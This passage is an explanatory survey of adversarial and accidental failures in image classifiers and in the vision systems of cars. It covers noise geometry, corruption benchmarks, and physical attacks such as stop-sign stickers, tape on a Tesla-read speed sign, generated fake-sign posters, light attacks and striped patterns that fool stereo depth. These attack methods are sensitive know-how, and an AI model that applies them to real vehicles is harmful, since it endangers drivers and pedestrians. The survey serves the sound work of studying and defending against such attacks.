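Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance $d$ from an image. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has, so the error rate is

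$$m = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(m).$$

This is the same expression that gives the guaranteed length in randomised smoothing.

Take noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ and a classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The noise itself is much longer, because it changes every value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so typical noise has a length of

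$$0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39.$$

The classifier correctly labels 99% of images at distance 39, but it still makes an error at about 1/167 of that distance. If every pixel value mattered equally, an attacker could reach that error by changing about 15% of the values by one brightness level.

Lowering a classifier's error rate in noise moves the boundary away from the image very slowly. Cutting the rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.48. An attacker who may change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 can move the image up to 1.74. To keep a flat boundary beyond that distance, the classifier would have to err on this noise no more than about once in $10^{67}$ tries, and no random test could confirm such a rate.

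### How flat real boundaries are

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues measured how far off it is. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network erred on 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some of them trained on noisy images. Most results were close to the formula's prediction.

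In one of their examples, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. From that rate, the formula estimates that the nearest poodle error is 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when the attack could target any wrong class, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. The rate of one kind of error in noise therefore doesn't show whether another kind is closer.

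An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the prediction, and its nearest error was further away than the formula implies. The PGD attack can miss the nearest error, which could explain part of that gap.

The relation did not hold for handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network apparently learned to turn each grey value into black or white, which removes small changes. It resisted small attacks but did worse than an ordinary network in noise, with 78.2% accuracy against 96.9% at $\sigma = 0.3$. Under "pepper" noise, which overwrites random pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4% for the ordinary network.

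If a classifier errs on a share $m$ of noisy images, with $m$ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy images are within a distance $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$ of an error. This result does not assume a flat boundary, though a flat one keeps the errors as far away as possible. For example, a classifier that errs on 1% of images with $\sigma = 0.1$ noise must have errors within 0.23 of at least half of those images. The inequality does not cover clean images, so the digit network can be an exception.

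### Fog, blur and file compression

Noise is only one thing that can spoil a picture. ImageNet-C, a test collection by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, applies 15 common corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five strengths, and CIFAR-10-C does much the same for the smaller images. Ford and colleagues ran three versions of one CIFAR-10 network on it, with these accuracies averaged over the five strengths:

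| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise ($\sigma = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by almost five points, even though the network saw none of these corruptions in training. But it greatly reduced accuracy on some of them. At the strongest loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with training on noise. A developer whose cameras work in fog, which reduces contrast, would do better with the ordinary network.

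An accidental change to an image can also be as hard to see as an attack. An ImageNet network trained on noise got 57% of images right under the strongest Gaussian noise in the collection. It got only 10% right on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files. The network classified one noisy picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but classified it as a submarine after compression. People struggle to tell the compressed images from the uncompressed ones.

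Newer models do much better on ImageNet-C, but the improvement is difficult to interpret. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that large collections of web images already contain blur and compression, so a model may have been trained on the test's corruptions. Its six new kinds of distortion, designed to be unfamiliar even to such models, were still difficult for the best systems of the time, including Gemini and GPT-4o. Familiar edits can also cause problems. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that convert an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Nine kinds of everyday edit, such as brightness changes, generally altered those numbers enough to count as a failure, and the edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the numbers.

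### New photographs of the same things

Collecting new images is a harder check on accidental failure than corrupting existing test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped significantly on both. However, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one.

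That regularity matters for judging robustness, because a model can do better on new photographs just by being better overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new data but loses far more. They therefore compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

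$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new data. The function $\beta$ is the trend among 78 ordinary models, which predicts $\text{acc}_2$ from $\text{acc}_1$. The quantity $\rho$ is called effective robustness, and it is positive when the model is more accurate on the new data than the trend predicts.

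*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Ordinary models' accuracy on the original ImageNet test almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of the test. Special training methods seldom made a model do better on ImageNetV2 than this trend predicted. Training on much more varied data sometimes did, but the best such model only reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. People do about equally well on the old and new photographs, so the new ones are not simply harder.

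### Searching for bad camera angles

All these tests change the data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for errors on images from the same distribution as the training data. They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects, choosing the camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges, and drew the test images from the same ranges, so distribution shift could not explain any error on them.

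ResNet18, a widely used network, classified about 75% of the test images correctly. For images it had classified correctly, the researchers used a program to search for small changes to the camera settings that would make it fail. The search succeeded in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera position. Changing the lighting instead succeeded in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. Across seven networks, the success rate ranged from 45% to 86% for the camera and from 25% to 65% for lighting. Three transformer networks, a newer design than ResNet18, were the most vulnerable to both.

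Madan and colleagues call their method an adversarial search rather than an attack, because it adds no artificial noise and every image it finds could have appeared in the training data. It is still an attack if judged by intent, although a photographer could take the same picture by accident.

ResNet18 would misclassify about 25 of every 100 images of these objects taken from random angles. Someone who could also adjust each angle slightly could defeat about 71% of the other 75, leaving about 22 correct. The 71% therefore measures adversarial risk, and it would badly overstate how often a careless photographer's images are misclassified.

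A moving camera falls somewhere between natural variation and attack. It passes through many neighbouring views, good and bad, but nobody deliberately picks the bad ones. Taori and colleagues used video tests that score a model on the worst frame near a chosen one. The frames are all natural, but the tests select the worst one, as an attacker would.

They also tested models on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified them. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Newer models soon stop making many of the errors in a fixed set, but an attacker can search each new model for errors again.

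### Whether training for one helps with the other

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods on both random noise and attacks. Their noise scores leave out images that a model got wrong to begin with, which flatters a model with low ordinary accuracy. Counting those images as errors gives the following results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, where "noise" means changing each pixel value by a random amount up to the stated limit:

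| Training | No change | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 49.5% |

Training on noise made the network more resistant to noise but barely helped against the attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings resistance to noise "for free", but the table supports this only for strong noise. Under weak noise, the adversarially trained network makes more errors than the ordinary one because it is less accurate in general.

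Ford and colleagues had found that training on noise moderately improves resistance to attack, which seems to conflict with these results. The flat-boundary formula suggests how both could be true. Noise training can move the nearest error several times further away but still leave it within the attacker's limit, so researchers see the improvement when they measure distances or use small limits, but not when they use larger limits. Results also depend on the choice of attack, as another method based on random noise had 33% accuracy under PGD but 0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

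A noise test can still expose a bad defence without anyone having to write a new attack. Ford and colleagues tested several image defences that stronger attacks had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Passing the test is weak evidence that a defence works, though, as the noise-trained network in the table shows.

The link with natural changes is weaker still. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and robustness to attack ($-0.05$), and only a weak one with robustness to corruptions ($0.24$). However, on two sets of video frames, adversarially trained models did 6.7 and 4.9 points better than their ordinary accuracy predicted, though that accuracy was so low that they still generally did worse than ordinary models on the frames. On ImageNet-R, which contains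 paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model did beat its ordinary counterpart, by 5.7 points.

A larger and more recent comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), had mostly similar results. Across 326 ImageNet models, it found no statistically significant correlation between robustness to attack and robustness to either corruptions or new kinds of image, such as sketches. It measures robustness as a fraction of a model's normal accuracy. In 11 matched pairs, adversarial training raised the score under attack from 0.12 to 0.52. The score on new kinds of image rose from 0.60 to 0.63 and the score on corruptions fell from 0.66 to 0.62, but neither change was statistically significant.

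The attack and corruption scores can also move in opposite directions. In the same study, a long training recipe called A1 raised the attack score from 0.12 to 0.47 without adversarial training but lowered the corruption score from 0.50 to 0.06. A model can score high under FGSM and PGD merely because it hides its gradient, but Hesse and colleagues checked their measure against AutoAttack and reached very similar conclusions.

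Models that learn from images and captions show the reverse pattern. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), CLIP, an OpenAI model of this kind, got 68.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right and averaged 62.6% on three shifted test sets, but got essentially none right under attack. Further training on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs to 81.3% but cut its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 65.6%, and its accuracy under attack stayed at zero. CLIP's varied training data helps it recognise a drawing of a dog but doesn't protect it from an attacker who calculates which pixels to change.

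*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation of why adversarial training sometimes helps with natural shift and sometimes hurts. A standard example is a classifier trained to tell land birds from water birds using photographs where water birds nearly always appear over water. The classifier can use the bird itself, which is a reliable cue, or the unreliable background.

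Suppose that each feature gives a score, averaging 1 for the bird and 3 for the background when they point to the right class. An attack that can shift every score by 0.5 reduces these averages to 0.5 and 2.5. The background goes from three times as informative as the bird to five times, so training on attacked images pushes a classifier to rely more on the background. If the bird had the higher score, the same attack would push the classifier towards the bird.

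Wang and colleagues proved results of this kind for linear classifiers and confirmed them on artificial data. They also found that when the misleading association is only moderate, attacks that limit the change to each value can reduce reliance on the background, even if the background is fairly easy to read. Whether real image features behave as neatly is an open question.

Robustness to attack also falls when the data changes. *OODRobustBench* (2023) tested 706 models built to resist attacks under distribution shift. Their robustness fell on average by 18% or 31% for CIFAR-10, depending on how the size of the attacker's changes was measured, and by 24% for ImageNet. Robust accuracy measured on familiar images is therefore likely to overestimate robust accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

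### Why the errors lie so close

Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations for why a classifier can label an image correctly but mislabel a nearly identical one. None of these explanations is generally accepted.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are too linear, so many tiny changes add up. Ford and colleagues' measurements support this, since errors usually appeared at about the distance that a flat boundary implies. However, the account derives errors close to the original image from errors in noise, and linearity alone does not explain why these networks err in noise so often when people cope with it far better. The digit network that resisted small changes but failed in noise also shows that the two kinds of error need not occur together.

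A related explanation is high-dimensional geometry. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound for a simple artificial dataset that relates a classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. On such data, even a very accurate classifier must have errors close to most inputs. The same bound may not hold for real photographs, and Ford and colleagues note that current classifiers may be well short of any such limit, in which case geometry would not be the constraint on their performance.

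Madan and colleagues favour the explanation that most inputs lie close to the true border between classes, so a model that places the border slightly wrong will make errors near many of them. They tested this on points from two separate boxes, which a simple decision tree can tell apart. Neural networks with over 99% accuracy still made errors near almost every point they classified correctly, and plots of one network's answers showed these errors clustered along the border between the classes. But the search found such errors even in data with only five dimensions, where few small changes can add up. High dimension evidently makes nearby errors easier to produce but is not necessary for them.

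Another explanation is that adversarial examples are a by-product of useful learning. Wang and colleagues credit Ilyas and colleagues (2019) with the idea that models are vulnerable because they rely on "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images until a network misclassified each one, labelled the images with those wrong classes, and trained a new network only on these images. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

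Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are plain mistakes. The water background in the bird example survives small pixel changes but still misleads the classifier when a duck walks onto a lawn. The features that are fragile under attack are not necessarily the ones that fail under natural shift, which fits the weak correlations between the two kinds of robustness.

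Too little training data is another possible cause. In Madan and colleagues' two-box task, networks became robust once the training set was large enough, but they needed almost a hundred times as many points with 100 dimensions as with 20. With 500 dimensions, even 10 million points were too few. Adding 20,000 of the discovered errors to 100,000 training points made no difference. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the PGD-trained network resisted attack on about 74% of its training images but only 49% of new ones, a gap that more data might narrow.

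Training data does not fully explain robustness either. When Madan and colleagues retrained a robust network on the same points from different random starting values, the search succeeded 99% of the time. Hesse and colleagues found that transformers trained on a larger image collection improved on nearly every measure except robustness to attack, where the score fell from 0.21 to 0.17, although the statistical evidence for this drop is weak.

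*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers the most recent explanation, arguing that attackers exploit interference between the features a network has learned. A feature is something meaningful, such as fur or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A network can hold more features than it has neurons if it lets their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This overlap causes interference, because activating one feature partly activates others.

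As an illustration, suppose that the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. Raising every one of them by a barely noticeable 0.1 adds

$$200 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 1$$

to the activity for "cat", though nothing catlike has entered the picture. Natural images seldom disturb so many features in the same direction at once, which would explain why the problem is so much worse under attack than in ordinary use.

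In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in toy models, where changing the amount of superposition changed the model's robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition. That result would also appear if adversarial training made the network robust for some other reason and reduced superposition as a side effect. To show that superposition causes the weakness in a real image classifier, researchers would need to reduce superposition directly and then attack the network.

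## Road signs and the cars that read them

To fool a car's camera, an attacker has to change something on the road, such as a stop sign, rather than set individual pixel values as in the laboratory attacks on image classifiers. The camera then photographs the altered object from wherever the car is. This makes evasion much harder, though researchers have managed it against production cars. Production cars also misread unaltered signs.

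### From pixels to printed objects

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the main obstacles to attacking real road signs. Distance, angle and light change as the car approaches. The attacker can alter the sign but not its background. A change of a few brightness levels may be too faint for the camera to register, and printers can't reproduce every colour. In early tests, images made with the standard digital attacks often stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint.

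Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of this problem with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates many views of the object and looks for a single change that works on average across all of them:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big].$$

Here $x$ is the original object's colouring and $x'$ the altered one. $T$ is a distribution of views, and each view $t$ turns a colouring into the image a camera would record from some position in some light. The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen class $\hat{y}$. The second penalises a visible difference $d$ between the altered and original objects, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts.

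At each step, the attacker draws a batch of random views, calculates the gradient for each and moves the colours in the average direction. Suppose darkening one spot raises the score for the chosen class by 5 from straight ahead but lowers it by 3 from each of two side angles. An attack that used only the front view would darken the spot. The average effect over the three views is about $-0.3$, so the new method would not darken it, but would make a change that raised the score by even 1 from every angle.

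Athalye and his co-authors also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer, then printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times and a turtle twice. The attack worked less well on a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled baseball. A wider range of views required a larger change, so an attack that has to work from every viewpoint is usually visible.

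### Patches

If the change will be visible anyway, the attacker may as well confine it to a small area and make it as strong as possible. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did this with a printed sticker. They averaged over the surrounding scene as well as the view:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T,\; l\sim L}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid B(p,x,l,t))\big],$$

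where $B(p,x,l,t)$ is the photograph $x$ after the attacker has rotated or resized the patch $p$ by $t$ and pasted it at location $l$. Because $x$ varies too, the finished patch doesn't depend on what else is in the picture.

In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They think the sticker works because a classifier has to name one object per image and so learns to pick the most prominent one, and the sticker is more prominent to the network than any real object.

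An attacker can share the file for such a patch, and anyone with a colour printer can use it without knowing any machine learning. However, the researchers' sticker had only a modest effect on a commercial image-recognition app they hadn't trained it on, and only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

Eykholt and colleagues combined the averaging over views with a restriction on where the change may go. Their attack, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, solves

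$$\min_\delta \; \lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the first term limits the size of the change $\delta$ within the stickers. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't produce. The last term is the classifier's average loss for the target class $y^*$ over many images $x_i$ of the sign. $T_i$ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in each image. The images included real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because simulated views may miss physical effects.

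To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first computed a change that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured altering few pixels. The pixels that still changed showed where the classifier was weakest. The researchers then designed stickers to cover those places and resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

The researchers attacked two classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN recognised American signs with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN recognised mostly German signs with 95.7% accuracy. They tried to make each classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, 45 for the first and 80 for the second.

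| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in still photographs | Success in video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers styled as "LOVE HATE" graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers styled as abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers styled as abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

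The still photographs covered 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from 5 to 40 feet. For the video, a car drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while a phone filmed, and the researchers classified every tenth frame. Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and an angle of 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

No self-driving car was tested, though these numbers became famous as evidence that stickers could fool one. The attackers had the classifiers' parameters and cropped each image around the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended answer in 70% of images on one classifier and 60% on the other, though most of the remaining answers were wrong too.

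A car has to find a sign in the scene before reading it, so it needs a detector, a model that both locates and names objects. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector called YOLO.

### Tape on a speed-limit sign

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published an attack on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras came from the supplier Mobileye. Its researchers had started with their own classifier, connected to a webcam, which they could fool only by putting four stickers in particular places on a 35 mph sign. When they showed that sign to the Teslas, both cars read it as 85 mph.

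The researchers removed stickers one at a time to see when the error would disappear, but the display kept showing 85, even with only a single piece of black tape, about two inches long, extending the middle bar of the 3. On cars with the right features, a driver could double-tap the cruise-control lever to set the speed to the limit the car had read. In the test, the Tesla began to accelerate, and the tester braked well before it reached 85.

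The tape attack required no gradients or simulated views, and a strip of dirt might have had the same effect. According to Digital Trends, Intel, which owned Mobileye, disputed that this was an adversarial attack, since the tape might also have misled human drivers. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration. The tape was an evasion attack because someone applied it to cause an error. Intel's objection is relevant to whether the camera was unusually brittle, and testing that would require comparing it with people reading the sign at speed.

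McAfee told Fortune (2020) that the problem was not a serious risk to motorists and described its work as "highly academic". Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye cameras in new cars. A 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee's testing of it was very limited.

### Four cars and thirty attacks

An attack's success on one camera is little evidence that it will work on others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large test of such attacks on commercial systems, using four car models from 2023 and 2024 by some of the best-selling brands in the United States. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which result belongs to which car.

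Wang and his co-authors tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from detecting it. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: a version of RP2 for detectors and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On the models used in the original papers, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals, and SIB performed better.

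The cars' software was secret, so the researchers used transfer attacks, building each attack separately on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, giving five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates, there were 30 combinations to test. The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving past every altered sign three times at 5 mph.

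| Car | Sign | Attack set-ups that hid the sign | Car stores detected signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect on any pass. The other two, RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from car 2 every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs on every pass.

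The original success rates did not reliably predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed against all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two that succeeded. Car 2's stop-sign function was more vulnerable to those two set-ups than the academic models had been. Wang and colleagues did not know why, but one of their guesses was that the maker had tuned it to avoid false alarms.

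With only three passes per combination, an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three in one test out of eight, so a few of the 28 failures may be attacks that work occasionally. They can't all be, and the low overall success rate is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, since it counts every car sold by five brands and they tested only one model from each of four.

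### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% comes from how researchers measure an attack's success. The original papers mostly counted the share of video frames in which an attack worked. A driver cares whether the car shows the right sign when it matters, which depends on what the car does with its detections.

Wang and his colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still acted as if the sign were there. They had stored its type and location until they passed the spot, which Wang and his colleagues call spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking typically retains a detection for less than three seconds.

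With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it. An attack that fakes a sign has to work only once. If each of $m$ moments is independent and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, then

$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

For an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten moments,

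$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35, \qquad 1 - 0.1^{10} = 0.9999999999.$$

The attacker hides the sign on about one approach in three but fakes one on almost every approach, because hiding has to work at every moment and faking only once. To hide the sign on 90% of approaches, the attack would need about a 99% chance of working at each moment. A faking attack with a 10% chance at each moment would still succeed on 65% of approaches.

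Real moments aren't independent, because consecutive frames show nearly the same picture in the same light. An attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If all ten moments had the same outcome, both hiding and faking would succeed 90% of the time. With this kind of positive dependence, hiding succeeds between 35% and 90% of the time, and faking between 90% and nearly 100%. In Wang and colleagues' road tests, all three passes gave the same result for every combination of attack and car, which also suggests that success depends more on the combination than on chance from moment to moment.

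The formula also treats every distance alike, although attacks tend to work less well at some distances than at others. When Wang and his co-authors tested RP2 using full knowledge of a detector, it hid the stop sign in all frames between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres, with an average of 56.8%. Taking the memory into account, they estimated that it would hide the sign on 6.6% of approaches. They estimated that SIB transfer attacks would hide a stop sign 12.4% of the time and fake one 64.2% of the time.

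Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the road, because car 1 had no such memory and still resisted all six. Car 2 had it but missed the stop sign in two set-ups, so the stickers in those set-ups must have worked throughout the approach.

### Images that only a car reads as a sign

Later results are consistent with the idea that faking is easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that a car detects as a sign but people don't. Their method, DiffSign, guides the generator with two penalties. One pushes the image towards what a surrogate detector detects as the target sign, and without it the attack almost never worked. The other keeps the image from looking like the real sign. When it was removed, the success rate stayed high, but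 the images often contained the word "STOP", which people would recognize.

They printed the results as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. On average, the detector identified the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. The fake 5 km/h limit worked at least 96% of the time in sun, cloud and darkness, while the fake stop sign's success rate fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night.

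Ma and colleagues then tested two commercial cars, one with the 5 km/h poster and the other with a poster meant to be read as "children crossing". Over ten passes in each arrangement, the false sign appeared on the car's display 97% of the time. They produced a more dangerous result, an emergency stop, only in a simulator.

The posters were fairly conspicuous. Of 121 people who looked at such images, only 21% thought they contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life. An attacker might not mind, since displaying an odd poster on the back of a van breaks no obvious rule.

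Other researchers have changed the light on the sign rather than the sign itself. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier read it as 80. Another attack flickers LEDs too fast for people to notice. The camera records an image line by line, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes across the sign. A third uses reflective patches that have no effect until headlights hit them at night.

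### Stripes that mislead depth estimates

Brittleness also affects how cars and robots judge distance. Many use two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in clearly different places in the two images and a distant one in almost the same place. The software finds where each point in the left image reappears in the right one, and the shift $d$ between them gives the depth:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

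where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras.

A regular pattern makes the match ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this through the matching cost $C(x,d)$, which is low when a point $x$ looks like the point $d$ pixels away in the other image. If the pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for every whole number $n$, and several shifts look equally good. Take cameras half a metre apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object 10 metres away has a shift of 50 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 60 fits just as well and puts the object at 8.3 metres, while a shift of 40 puts it at 12.5.

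Stripes alone don't always work. When the DepthVanish researchers put a simple repeated pattern on a small patch 7 metres away, the estimated distance was 7.1 metres, so they designed more elaborate patterns. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole vehicle with a calculated texture. In its simulations, a human figure wearing such a texture blended into the background of the depth map.

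*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a University of Florida news release from September 2026, describes a physical test in which researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system in the car behind judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The release gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the attack is.

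Rampazzi stressed that a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. Her team therefore tried to fix the matching algorithm instead of training models on more examples of bad patterns. The modified algorithm detects repeating patterns and avoids choosing a wrong match. If that works, it should help with both the fence and the projector.

### How often cars misread signs by accident

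The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in new cars since 2024. The system shows the current speed limit and may warn the driver or intervene. Thatcham Research, the British motor insurers' research centre, tested several such systems on public roads and found them wrong surprisingly often.

The MG ZS displayed the wrong speed limit about one time in four, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. IOTA reports that the worst performer was right over 91.3% of the distance driven but at only 74.3% of events. The best car was right over 98.39% of the distance and at 90.3% of events, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

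As with attacks, the results depend on the choice of measure. Official tests score cars by distance travelled, while Thatcham scored each change of speed limit, according to Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them*. A car that shows the wrong limit through a short village loses little in a distance-based score, but the driver sees the error exactly when the limit matters. On a journey with 20 changes of limit, even the best car would get about two wrong.

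*Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a section of a Kia owner's manual, lists some of the causes, including shadows on the sign, signs close together, and other numbers that the system mistakes for a speed limit. The system may also read a sign correctly but apply it to the wrong road, because the sign stands between the main road and an exit or is attached to another vehicle. A better image classifier wouldn't fix that error. Thatcham's figures probably also include faults in map data, so they measure the whole system and not just its reading of signs.

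### Accidents and attacks compared

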